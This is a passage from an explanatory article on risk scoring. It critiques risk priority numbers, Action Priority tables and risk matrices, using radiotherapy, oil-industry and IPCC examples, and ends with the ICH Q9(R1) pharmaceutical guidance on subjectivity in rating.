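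Part of this gap reflects real differences between the centres. A corrupted spreadsheet ranked as the top risk in Boston but much lower in Detroit, where staff had additional checks on the dose. Raters were instructed to ignore such checks, but Ahmed and colleagues suspect that some took them into account. O'Donnell and colleagues had described the same confusion over existing controls nine years earlier.

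Professions also disagreed within a single centre. In Detroit, the radiation therapists, who program the treatment time, gave the risk of programming it wrongly an RPN of 12.5. The physicists, who oversee safety, gave it 420. By the rating scale's definitions, the therapists thought the error would happen at most 0.02% of the time and that checks would catch 99.99% of cases. The physicists thought it would happen 0.5% to 1% of the time and that checks would catch 95%. Multiplying the probabilities shows that the physicists expected around 25,000 times as many uncaught errors as the therapists. The RPNs differ by a factor of only 34, which in this case greatly understates the disagreement.

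Ahmed and colleagues don't know which group was right, and point out that they wouldn't have needed the exercise if they'd had enough data to tell. *Real-time gated proton therapy* found a similar pattern for another kind of radiotherapy machine, with raters agreeing more closely within one group than when a second group joined.

By contrast, a team tends to agree with its own earlier ratings. When the Detroit physicists repeated their ratings two years later, their scores had fallen by 33 points on average, perhaps because they had grown comfortable with the machine. But 16 of their original top 20 failures were still in the top 20, far more than expected by chance. An organisation that compares its scores only with its own earlier ones could therefore overestimate their reliability.

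### Replacing the product with a lookup table

The car industry had done much to spread the RPN, but in 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German carmakers' association, the VDA, published a joint handbook with an alternative called Action Priority. A team still gives each fault three ratings from 1 to 10, but then looks them up in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. High means the team must act or justify in writing why the existing controls are enough. Medium means it should do one or the other, and low means action is optional.

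The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. This is the part for faults with a severity of 9 or 10, from the version that Barsalou reproduces:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8–10** | High | High | High | High |
| **6–7** | High | High | High | High |
| **4–5** | Medium | High | High | High |
| **2–3** | Low | Low | Medium | High |
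| **1** | Low | Low | Low | Low |

This removes the problems that come from multiplying. There are no impossible scores, and renumbering the levels changes nothing as long as each combination keeps its place in the table. The table also separates some very different faults with the same RPN. Barsalou compares a life-threatening fault rated 10 × 6 × 2 with a barely noticeable one rated 2 × 6 × 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the table gives the first a high priority and the second a low one.

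However, a one-point change in a rating can still change the priority sharply. The vial stopper, with a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 4, gets a low priority, which requires no action. If the team raises occurrence to 4, the priority skips medium and becomes high, and the team must act. A one-point difference in judgement could have the same effect under the RPN. The stopper also shows that a method can emphasise severity and still require no action when a dangerous fault seems rare and easy to catch.

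The bottom row needs care outside car manufacturing. If a team rates occurrence at 1, the priority is low however severe the harm and however poor the checks. That is reasonable if engineers have designed the fault out. But nobody has the data to justify a 1 for a catastrophe with no track record, such as many of those in AI safety frameworks, and a team that chooses 1 anyway is never required to act on the risk.

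Action Priority also groups together faults with very different ratings. A fault with the worst rating on all three scales gets the same "high" as one rated 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detection, so the table doesn't show which to fix first. The handbook partly avoids this criticism by describing the result as a priority for action, not a level of risk.

The table also doesn't make people agree on the ratings. For a wrongly programmed treatment time, the Detroit therapists' ratings would give a low priority, while the physicists' ratings would give a high one.

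*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the TG-100 rule with Action Priority on the same ratings. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 possible failures in radiotherapy. They discussed the failures they disagreed about but did not have to change their ratings, and they still disagreed most about detection. The TG-100 rule selected 30 failures, and Action Priority selected seven of those 30.

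Rangel and colleagues consider this shorter list clearer and more focused, and they found the new method easier to apply. But 19 of the 30 failures had a severity of 8 or 9, and Action Priority left out 16 of those, including a collision with the patient and the use of the wrong version of a treatment plan. Those failures may well be rare enough to leave out, but the study had no accident data to show whether doing so was wise.

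They also suggest that Action Priority is less sensitive to differences between raters, but their own counts appear to conflict with this. The shorter list came from combining the lowest occurrence rating anyone gave with the highest severity rating and the average detection rating. Action Priority selected eight failures when all the ratings were averaged, and 38 when the worst rating on each scale was used. For these three combinations, the TG-100 rule selected 30, 24 and 30. Its counts vary less partly because it always takes the top quarter of the RPNs.

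Barsalou's simulation suggests that the change may not save much work either. An RPN cut-off of 100 called for action on 5,141 of the 10,000 sets of ratings, while Action Priority rated 5,275 of them high or medium. A company would save work only if it acted on just the 3,199 rated high. The simulation made every rating equally common, which is unlikely in a real factory.

### When rough sorting is good enough

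Many practitioners accept most of this criticism and still use RPNs. They argue that the score is only a rough way to sort a long list, and that an FMEA is valuable mainly because it gets people to think about what could go wrong. Even Wheeler says that before production starts, when there is no data, an imperfect FMEA is better than doing nothing. Shebl's teams also found it useful to map the process together.

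Some evidence supports the first part of this defence. An abstract in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), from a conference of medical physicists, describes a team that rated 81 steps in a treatment process and split them evenly into high, intermediate and low risk. On review, the team wanted to move only ten steps to another group. The individual scores varied a good deal more than the groupings.

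But the people who reviewed the groups had also supplied the ratings, so their agreement is weak evidence of what another team would have done. The gaps between groups were also small. The lowest score in the intermediate group was 74.3, and the highest in the low group was 74.1. Without the review, that 0.2 difference would have decided which group those steps belonged to.

Rough sorting works best when one fault rates higher than another on every scale, or when a team compares its own ratings and the scores are far apart. It works poorly for comparing departments or companies, as the two cancer centres show. Somebody should also read the list afterwards and be free to move a severe fault up, whatever its score.

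The defence depends most on what happens to the lowest-ranked faults. Ahmed and colleagues started with their top 20 and planned to consider the rest of the 87 in later rounds. Under that plan, a score that is too low only delays attention to a fault, whereas a cut-off can end it. With a limit of 100, nobody has to look again at the stopper, which scored 96, until patients start getting infections.

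## What goes wrong in a risk matrix, and when is one still useful?

Many people who use risk matrices multiply the likelihood and severity ratings to get a score, which is open to the same objection as a risk priority number. But a matrix has other faults even when the assessor only reads off a colour, because it divides likelihood and severity into bands and treats all risks in a cell alike. Two risks of very different sizes can therefore get the same colour (range compression), and the smaller of two risks can get the worse colour (rank reversal).

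In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that careful design can rule out only the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the main steps of the argument, and Cox's paper gives the full proof.

### The conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox defines the size of a risk as its probability times its harm (expected deaths, for example) and sets three conditions that a matrix should meet for its colours to agree with that size.

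The least demanding condition is weak consistency, which requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. Sensible-looking grids can fail it. One example is the grid with likelihood bands of under 2%, 2% to 20%, and over 20% a year, and severity bands of under 10 deaths, 10 to 999, and 1,000 or more. On that grid, a 21% chance of killing 10 people is red and a 1.9% chance of killing 900 is green, although the first has about 2 expected deaths a year and the second about 17.

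Betweenness means that a small increase in likelihood and severity can't move a risk directly from green to red, because amber must lie between them.

Consistent colouring means that risks of the same size get the same colour, which no grid can fully achieve. A 50% chance of 20 deaths, a 20% chance of 50 and a 10% chance of 100 all come to 10 expected deaths. On a graph of likelihood against severity, they lie on a downward-sloping curve. The borders between cells are vertical or horizontal, so they can't follow the curve. Cox therefore applies this condition only to red and green, and lets amber cells hold a mixture.

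Together, these conditions restrict how the cells can be coloured. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the grid divides each into thirds. If the top-left cell is green and the cell to its right is red, a risk with a likelihood of 0.99 and a severity of 0.32 is green, although its size is about 0.32. A risk with a likelihood of 0.68 and a severity of 0.34 is red, although its size is only 0.23. The same misranking occurs wherever a red cell and a green cell share an edge, so a consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

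Red can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either, because those cells include risks with a likelihood or severity of almost zero. The bottom-right cell, for instance, includes a one-in-a-million chance of the worst harm on the scale, which is smaller than nearly everything in the green corner. Only one colouring of the 3×3 grid meets all the conditions:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
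|---|---|---|---|
| **⅔ to 1** | Green | Amber | Red |
| **⅓ to ⅔** | Green | Amber | Amber |
| **0 to ⅓** | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 grid also has only one permitted colouring, in which the four cells in the top-right corner are red. A 5×5 grid has two, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021).

In the bottom row of this table, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green. This is correct as a ranking, because every red risk is larger. But many companies read green as "acceptable", and Cox's conditions don't support that reading. They concern only the order of the risks, so a green risk can still be far too large to accept.

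### How often the colours settle a comparison

Even in the permitted 3×3 grid, colour guarantees the order of two risks only if one is red and the other green, because amber overlaps with both. If hazards were spread evenly over the nine cells, about 12% of random pairs would have one red and one green. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs. The matrix may still rank the other pairs correctly, but somebody who sees only the colours can't be sure.

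The ranking can also be worse than chance. Suppose a company divides likelihood at 50% and losses at £50,000, on a scale that stops at £100,000. Risks that are low on both scales are green, risks that are high on both are red, and the rest are amber. The company has three hazards:

| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and cheap | 65% | £10,000 | £6,500 | Amber |
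| In between | 40% | £35,000 | £14,000 | Green |
| Rare and costly | 15% | £60,000 | £9,000 | Amber |

The green hazard is the largest of the three, so choosing between it and either of the others by colour would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

This happens because likelihood falls as severity rises, which Cox calls a negative correlation. Eight to Late points out that such patterns are common, since many organisations face both frequent small losses and rare large ones. A negative correlation doesn't make every matrix worse than useless, because the result depends on where the hazards lie relative to the borders. But a company can't tell from the colours whether it has this problem.

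Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a real matrix from the American military standard MIL-STD-882C. One vehicle spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent". The small spill gets a medium rating because its severity is negligible, while the large one gets a high rating. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the amount from the large one.

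A fair objection to some of these examples is that expected harm isn't the only reasonable measure. Ten pounds of fuel spilled into a stream all at once might do more damage than the same amount in drips, and a society might care more about one accident that kills 1,000 people than about 1,000 accidents that kill one each. But giving large disasters extra weight makes the next problem worse, because there the matrix neglects the largest ones.

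### A top band with no upper limit

The highest severity band on the grid of deaths is "1,000 or more". Consider two hazards that both belong in it:

- A 10% yearly chance of killing 2,000 people, or 200 expected deaths. The grid makes this red.
- A 0.1% yearly chance of killing 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. The grid makes this amber.

The matrix ranks the first hazard above the second, although the second has 50 times the expected harm. The second is 100 times less likely, so it sits one row lower. It is also 5,000 times more severe, but this doesn't raise its rank because both hazards are already in the highest severity column.

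Changing the colours won't solve this. The cell for unlikely and severe hazards includes both a 1% chance of 10 million deaths, which would make green absurd, and a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 deaths, which would make red absurd. That leaves amber, which could mean almost anything in that cell.

An extra column for "a million or more" would separate these two hazards, but 2 million deaths and 5 billion would then share a column. The world's population limits the possible death toll, so seven columns, each covering a tenfold range, would be enough to take the scale from 1,000 deaths to 10 billion. The lowest likelihood band also needs a lower limit, since "under 2%" includes everything down to zero.

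Closing the bands makes a big difference. This grid has the same colour pattern as the one that failed, but every band now covers a tenfold range, with a limit at both ends. The numbers in the cells are expected deaths per year.

| Yearly likelihood | 10 to 100 deaths | 100 to 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% to 100%** | Amber (1 to 100) | Red (10 to 1,000) | Red (100 to 10,000) |
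| **1% to 10%** | Green (0.1 to 10) | Amber (1 to 100) | Red (10 to 1,000) |
| **0.1% to 1%** | Green (0.01 to 1) | Green (0.1 to 10) | Amber (1 to 100) |

No green risk is now larger than a red one. Cox's rule against red cells along the edges doesn't apply here, because the scales no longer reach zero. The grid still fails betweenness where a green cell touches a red one at a corner, but a wider strip of amber would fix that. Each cell also still covers a hundredfold range of expected deaths. That is a lot of compression, but it has a limit that the reader can know.

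### Matrices in the oil industry

Most organisations don't design their matrices this way. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at how the oil and gas industry uses matrices. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 407 from 2000 onwards that mentioned risk matrices. Of these, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. After removing repeated examples, they had 30.

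All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight were structured so that a red risk could have a smaller expected loss than a yellow one. In the papers that gave enough detail to check, the highest severity band had no upper limit.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the faults with a published matrix for drilling a well. It rated a heavy loss of drilling fluid red, but rated a loss of well control and a blowout yellow. The fluid loss had a 40% chance of costing $1 million to $5 million, so its expected cost was about $1.2 million. The blowout had a 5% chance of costing more than $20 million. If it cost $50 million, as Thomas and colleagues assume, its expected cost would be $2.5 million, about twice that of the fluid loss. A blowout can also cost far more than $50 million. BP's Macondo disaster cost around $50 billion, and the matrix would put a loss of that size in the same band as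 a loss of $21 million.

The industry's papers also used inconsistent definitions and numbering. One paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years. Five of the 30 papers numbered their scales so that 1 was the worst level instead of the best. In the drilling example, the choice of numbering determines whether multiplying the ratings ranks the blowout first or last.

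Thomas and colleagues also looked for centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. In the only six papers with enough data, 83% of likelihood ratings and 52% of severity ratings avoided the highest and lowest levels. The first figure suggests some centring, but the second doesn't, because 60% of ratings on a five-point scale would avoid the ends by chance. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* reports better evidence from the consultant Douglas Hubbard, who found that 75% of ratings on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If that held for likelihood and severity independently, more than half of all risks would end up in four of the 25 cells.

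The review shows that badly built matrices were normal in papers that presented them as good examples. It doesn't show that oil companies made worse decisions because of them, since nobody compared those companies with others that used a different method. Thomas and colleagues also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk, which is a serious gap for a tool that several industry standards recommend.

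### Problems that better colours can't solve

Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices and similar scoring methods. The number is a little inflated because some problems overlap and the list counts arithmetic on ordinal scales in several forms. But it includes some important faults that have little to do with how the cells are coloured.

A risk matrix hides uncertainty. Suppose one assessor is confident that the yearly chance of an accident is between 4% and 6%, and another thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40% but gives 5% as a best guess. Both put the accident in the band from 2% to 20%. Their colleagues can't see that the first assessor has good evidence and the second is mostly guessing, although the second case might call for more research before a decision. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews several proposals for showing uncertainty on the diagram itself,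 but a team has to record the range before it can draw it.

Colours also can't be added. A 5% chance of 50 deaths is amber on the original grid. If the team lists three separate causes of the same accident, each with a chance of about 1.7%, it gets three greens. The danger hasn't changed, but the matrix no longer flags it. A team could do this just by being thorough. Adding the probabilities would reveal the problem, because they total about 5%.

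Placing a risk in one band rather than the next can also add a lot to development costs. Krisper describes ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, which combines ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into a safety level. For exposure, one level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It isn't clear where something that happens six times a year belongs. According to Krisper, dropping from the highest safety level to the one below can halve the development effort, so a manufacturer has a good reason to prefer the lower rating.

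Finally, assessors seldom find out whether they were right. A serious accident may not happen for years, and by then the people who rated it have often left. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods share this problem, and that they can also leave out an important factor. Krisper's research group was developing a quantitative tool, which may explain Krisper's enthusiasm for replacing matrices entirely. Replacing a matrix with probabilities would fix the problems with borders and addition, but it wouldn't help assessors find out whether their ratings were right.

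### What people think "very likely" means

Many matrices describe their bands in words, which people interpret differently. The best evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, officially defines its probability terms. For example, "very likely" means more than 90%, and "very unlikely" means less than 10%.

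In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood these terms as the IPCC intended. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers had no definitions, some could open a table of definitions whenever they liked, and others saw the numbers next to the words in every sentence.

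A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table helped only a little. Among readers who had it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official definition, compared with 3% of those without it. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. For "very unlikely", the typical estimate fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the 10% limit.

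Some of these errors may come from the wording of the sentences. Budescu and colleagues reworded some sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which left a few with awkward double negatives. Readers may also have confused what the IPCC meant with what they themselves believed about the climate. But a much larger follow-up, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again brought their answers closer to the definitions.

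Budescu also recommends moving the official limits to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, about 40% of readers' estimates agreed with limits based on Americans' everyday use of the words, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own limits. Part of this improvement probably comes from widening the extreme bands, since estimates are more likely to fall within a wider band. Wider bands would be a bad trade-off for rare disasters. If "very unlikely" covered everything up to 20%, readers would understand the term better but would have even less idea whether the chance was 10% or one in a million.

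Words for low probabilities can also affect how well supported a forecast seems. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* found that readers thought there was less scientific agreement behind a forecast with a negatively worded term, like "unlikely", than behind an equivalent one with a positive term. A reader who sees a catastrophe in the row marked "unlikely" might therefore also conclude that little evidence supports the warning.

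Severity is even harder to rate, because a single hazard can have many outcomes. Suppose an accidental release would probably kill five people but has a one-in-ten chance of killing 5,000. The most likely outcome is minor, the average of about 500 deaths is serious, and the worst case is severe. Three careful assessors could choose three different columns while agreeing on all the facts. Cox concludes that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A rule about which outcome to rate would at least make assessors consistent. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, rates the "reasonable worst-case scenario".

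Numbers and rules won't remove every disagreement. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied how people rated the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in beliefs and worldview that assessors seldom make explicit, and suggest that matrices used in this way may be of little or no benefit.

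### The case for keeping them

Practitioners have heard many of these criticisms and still like matrices. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the petroleum review in 2013, some of the audience replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold asked, "why should the goal be to keep it simple?" A reasonable answer is that senior managers have limited time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the tool because it draws their attention to the most significant issues without overwhelming them with detail about the rest.

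Even critics of risk matrices accept some use of them. Cox says that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Thomas and colleagues want companies to stop using them for any important decision, but concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because using one gets people to discuss the risks.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well matrices communicate in two experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. They based their designs on the National Risk Register, in which each likelihood band is five times higher than the one before. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph, and answered questions about them. The harder questions included which of two measures had reduced a risk more.

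In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 of these 18 questions right, and people who read the text got 7.2, a difference small enough to be chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75, and the gap between that score and the text group's was statistically significant. With either matrix, people got fewer than half the questions right on average, which is a weak result for a tool promoted mainly for its clarity.

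In their second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues found a much more effective change. When they labelled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, participants' average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. They had told both groups that each level was five times larger than the last, but the group with the ordinary labels had to remember this. The improvement remained when they excluded questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly.

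Nearly all the participants in the experiments were members of the public, not risk managers. They saw only one or two risks at a time, although a matrix's strength is displaying many at once. Sutherland and colleagues also supplied the ratings, so they tested whether people could read a matrix, not whether it had been filled in correctly. The evidence is still useful for organisations that intend to keep their matrices, because changing the labels takes almost no effort.

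Weather forecasters have perhaps the best conditions for using a matrix well. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for hazard warnings that addresses the perverse warnings matrices can produce and the lack of objective ways to check them. Forecasters issue warnings often and soon learn what the weather did, so they can correct a poor design. This fits Hubbard's view, as Eight to Late describes it, that simple scores can work well when they use real measurements and somebody checks them against results. In some clinical decisions, simple scoring formulas have outperformed experts' intuition. A company can't check its rating of a disaster this way if the disaster has never happened.

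### Which uses survive

A matrix is still a reasonable way to start on a long list of hazards, provided that its bands have numerical limits and that red and green can't overlap. The team can begin with the red hazards and then estimate the amber ones individually. It should look at the green ones later. Any hazard that might fall outside the scale, such as one with a small chance of killing millions, needs its own estimate from the start.

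A matrix can also display estimates that a team has already made. If it shows the probability and expected harm of each hazard, with a range for each, a manager gets a quick overview and can still check the numbers when two hazards look alike. A badly placed border between cells then does much less damage, because the matrix only displays the assessment.

A risk matrix is a poor basis for deciding how to spend a safety budget, because its colours don't reflect the cost of reducing each risk. Removing an amber risk for £10,000 may do more good than slightly reducing a red one for £1 million. Comparing different teams' colours is also unsafe unless the teams share definitions, and Ball and Watt's results suggest that even shared definitions may not be enough.

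Risk matrices are hardest to defend when people use them to decide that a rare but catastrophic risk is acceptable. Placing a hazard in the row for 0.1% to 1% requires estimating its probability to within a factor of ten, although matrices appeal to people here because they seem to avoid the need for a probability that nobody knows. A team can't choose a row without that estimate, and once it has one, it would do better to write it down and compare it with a limit directly, since the matrix would only discard information.

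## What did the revised pharmaceutical guideline change, and has it worked?

ICH adopted the revised guideline, Q9(R1), in January 2023, and it took effect in the EU that July. Most of the new text is about the people who do the rating and how carefully they should work. The guideline doesn't settle the arguments about multiplying ratings or colouring grids, and it never mentions risk priority numbers (RPNs). ICH put its advice on scores in the accompanying training slides.

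ICH kept the revision small. It left the scope unchanged, according to FDA slides on the draft, and added guidance on the four problems it had identified in 2020. It also wrote that it didn't intend the guideline to create expectations beyond the existing rules. ICH renamed the first step of an assessment from "risk identification" to "hazard identification". This small change is useful because a team now starts by asking what could go wrong before considering how large the risk is. ICH doesn't expect companies to rework their old assessments to match, according to *ICH Information Material on the ICH Q9 revision Quality Risk Management*.

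### The section on subjectivity

The new section on subjectivity, 5.3, is only four paragraphs long. The draft covered this material in a section on responsibilities. ICH gave the subject its own heading partly in response to the about 775 comments it received on the draft.

ICH writes that subjectivity can affect every stage of the process, especially identifying hazards and estimating probability and severity. It can arise when people perceive risks differently, the risk question is badly defined, or a tool has a poorly designed scale.

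A badly defined question is probably the easiest of these to fix. Suppose a company wants to buy its vial stoppers from a new supplier and asks a team, "What are the risks of this change?" A buyer will think of late deliveries and a microbiologist will think of leaks, so their ratings will differ even if they agree about everything. If the company asks whether the new stoppers could let bacteria into a vial during its two-year shelf life, both will rate the same thing. The draft didn't mention this problem, and the Parenteral Drug Association, a trade body for makers of injectable medicines, asked ICH to add it, according to EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2022).

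In this section, ICH advises companies in general terms to address bias and assumptions, use their tools properly, and make the most of relevant data and knowledge. Elsewhere in the guideline, ICH makes decision makers responsible for controlling subjectivity, which at least assigns the job to people with authority. EFPIA, the trade association of Europe's research-based drug companies, asked how anyone could ensure that subjectivity is controlled, and the guideline contains little that answers the question.

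### How much rigour a decision needs

In Section 5.1, ICH describes formality as a spectrum. At the high end, people from several departments use a recognised tool, perhaps with a facilitator, and write a separate report. At the low end, an engineer might add a few lines about risk to a form requesting a change to a machine.

Companies should choose a point on this spectrum based on uncertainty, importance and complexity. ICH defines uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about hazards, harms and the resulting risks. Importance is how much the decision matters to product quality, and complexity is how complicated the process or subject is.

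Including uncertainty helps with a problem in the guideline's older principle that effort should match the level of risk. The drug company Takeda and the PPTA, a trade association for makers of plasma medicines, pointed out that a company may not know whether a risk is low until it has assessed it. If a team guesses "low" at the start, it will do a light assessment, which is less likely to prove the guess wrong. But a team can often tell that it has no data on a fault even when it can't tell how dangerous the fault is, and under section 5.1 that lack of data is a reason to do more work.

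ICH also bars companies from using a lack of resources to justify less formality. EFPIA wanted this rule deleted because it was a general principle of good manufacturing and readers might find it judgemental, but ICH kept it. ICH still encourages companies to save effort on simple, well-understood questions, as long as they don't call a question simple just because they lack the time to look into it.

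Several organisations objected that "importance" is itself subjective. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) wanted to remove it because a very important decision can still be very easy. ICH kept it as a factor. In the draft, Section 5.2 already partly addressed the objection by allowing a simpler approach to an important decision if there is less uncertainty or complexity. But someone still has to judge importance, uncertainty and complexity, and a manager who wants a quick assessment can argue that the matter is well understood. The main safeguard is that a company must describe its general approach to formality in its quality system, so an inspector can check whether the company followed it.

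Gilead, another drug company, asked whether ICH expected companies to score the three factors. ICH wisely didn't include a formula. Rating uncertainty, importance and complexity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the ratings would introduce all the problems of an RPN before the assessment began.

Takeda and the PPTA also pointed out that some formal tools work badly when little is known. An FMEA relies on understanding the process, as the guideline acknowledges, so a long FMEA of a new process may be mostly guesswork. More formality should therefore mean more effort to find evidence and record what is missing, not necessarily more ratings.

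### Decisions that follow a rule

In section 5.2, ICH describes three ways of making decisions. In a highly structured process, a company formally analyses its options before choosing one. This suits important decisions with a lot of uncertainty or complexity. A less structured process relies mainly on existing knowledge. In a rule-based approach, the company has already decided what to do in certain circumstances, so staff don't carry out a new risk assessment each time.

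For example, a company might decide to discard any vaccine shipment that spends more than an hour above 8°C. Two warehouse managers who read the same temperature record will then make the same decision, whatever they think of the risk. The company still needs judgement to choose the limit, but it can do this once, with good data and without time pressure. If the limit is wrong, however, every manager will make the same mistake. ICH says that such rules may rest on an earlier understanding of the risks, so a company has to revisit them when that understanding changes.

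A cut-off on an RPN, such as requiring the company to act if the score is over 100, resembles a rule of this kind, but it depends on ratings that an FMEA team has to make up, whereas the warehouse managers read their number from a thermometer. People using the same cut-off can therefore still reach different decisions, or adjust a rating until the rule gives the answer they want.

### A scoring meeting, step by step

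The practical advice is in the training material, which ICH released in October 2023, as Eglovitch (2023), in *ICH releases Q9 training materials on quality risk management*, reported. ICH's slides on subjectivity include an outline for running an assessment, which ICH calls "Working Together, Alone". Combined with the advice on preparation, it goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers write down the risk question and agree what is in and out of scope. They send this to the team in advance, with a map of the process, data on its performance and an outline of the existing controls.
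2. At the first meeting, a facilitator explains the method and the biases that could affect the team.
3. The members work alone, and each lists the hazards that seem relevant.
4. The team meets to compare the lists and choose which hazards to assess further.
5. The members work alone again. They consider the current controls for each hazard, then estimate its likelihood and severity.
6. The team meets to discuss these estimates and the data behind them, and assesses each risk together.
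7. The team decides what further controls it needs, and can split up again if that would help.

The periods of working alone are meant to stop loud or senior people from having too much influence. An engineer who thinks a loose stopper deserves a 5 for occurrence will have written that down before the chair mentions last year's 2. That should weaken anchoring. It should also produce a longer list of hazards, because nobody has yet steered the group towards the familiar ones.

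The engineer could still give in at the second meeting. ICH suggests anonymous voting for this reason, and removing names from ideas so the team can discuss them as hypotheses. It doesn't explain what to do if the votes remain far apart, so a divided team could still record an average that nobody believes unless the facilitator insists on keeping both views.

A facilitator should make sure everyone gets a say and ask for evidence when somebody proposes a rating. EFPIA worried that relying on trained facilitators would let departments hand over risks they should manage themselves. ICH changed "trained" to "with experience and knowledge of the quality risk management process", which may reduce the number of training courses but doesn't really answer the concern. At least in the outline, the facilitator runs the discussion and the team makes the estimates.

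ICH is less consistent about experts. On one slide it cites research showing that biases generally affect subject-matter experts less than other people, but on a later one it warns that experts may be biased too. The warning seems safer to follow, because the Detroit physicists and therapists who disagreed so widely about programming errors were all experts in radiotherapy.

### What goes on the worksheet

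In the slides, ICH also recommends numerical criteria for occurrence scores where possible, with real incidents to show when each score is appropriate. A company might define a 3 as "about one in 100,000 vials, like the loose stoppers on line 2 last year". For severity, each level should have a clear description of the effect on the product, its availability or the patient.

This advice is sound and is the part most likely to help separate teams agree. Numbers also helped readers of climate reports in tests by Budescu and colleagues, though only partly. Clear definitions won't help much if a team has no idea how often a fault occurs.

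ICH also recommends writing down the reason for each score, with references to the data. When uncertainty is significant, the team should choose a higher rating, then look for more data and review the risk. The team also shouldn't count controls that aren't well established as reducing the risk.

These last two pieces of advice can change a score a great deal. The loose stopper originally scored 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. Suppose the company has used its current stoppers for only two weeks, and nobody has ever tested how many loose ones the camera catches. The worksheet might now look like this:

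| | Old rating | New rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | 9 | 9 | A contaminated injection could cause a fatal infection |
| **Occurrence** | 3 | 4 | One loose stopper in 100,000 last year, but only two weeks of data on the new type |
| **Detection** | 4 | 10 | No test of how well the camera works |
| **RPN** | 108 | 360 | |

The score has more than tripled although the production line hasn't changed. Most of the increase comes from the camera's detection rating, which gives the company a good reason to test the camera. If tests show that it works well, the detection rating can go back to 4 and the score falls to 144. This directly addresses the problem O'Donnell and Kartoglu described, in which companies rated faults as easy to detect when they had nothing in place to detect them.

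Raising a rating because of uncertainty is more debatable. It is a sensible precaution when the alternative is to ignore a fault that nobody understands. But the slides don't specify how much to add, so one team might raise the 3 to a 4 and another to a 6, which would give an RPN of 540. A 6 could also now mean either that stoppers often come loose, in which case the company should fix the machine, or that nobody knows how often they do, in which case it should collect data.

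A team could avoid this by recording a best estimate and a range, say 3 with a range of 2 to 6. The written reason partly serves the same purpose, as long as people read it. If they only see a ranked list of RPNs, they can't tell whether a fault is near the top because it is dangerous or because the team was being careful.

ICH prefers controls that prevent a fault to controls that detect it, and warns against relying too much on inspecting every finished item. But the guideline lists better detection as one way to control risk, which leaves an ambiguity similar to the one AstraZeneca raised in the consultation. AstraZeneca wanted a clearer warning that companies might choose better detection over a measure that would remove the risk. The warning appears in the slides but not in the part of the guideline that lists detection.

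### The official advice on RPNs

One slide lists "over-reliance on Risk Priority Numbers" as a source of subjectivity. ICH's advice there comes down to four points:

- RPNs are meant to help a company prioritise its risks.
- A company shouldn't use an RPN alone to accept a risk. It should also apply a second set of considerations, such as a rule that it must reduce any risk with a high severity score as far as possible.
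- It shouldn't rely too heavily on the RPN when deciding what to do, especially when the score is close to a cut-off.
- It should consider expressing risks in other ways too.

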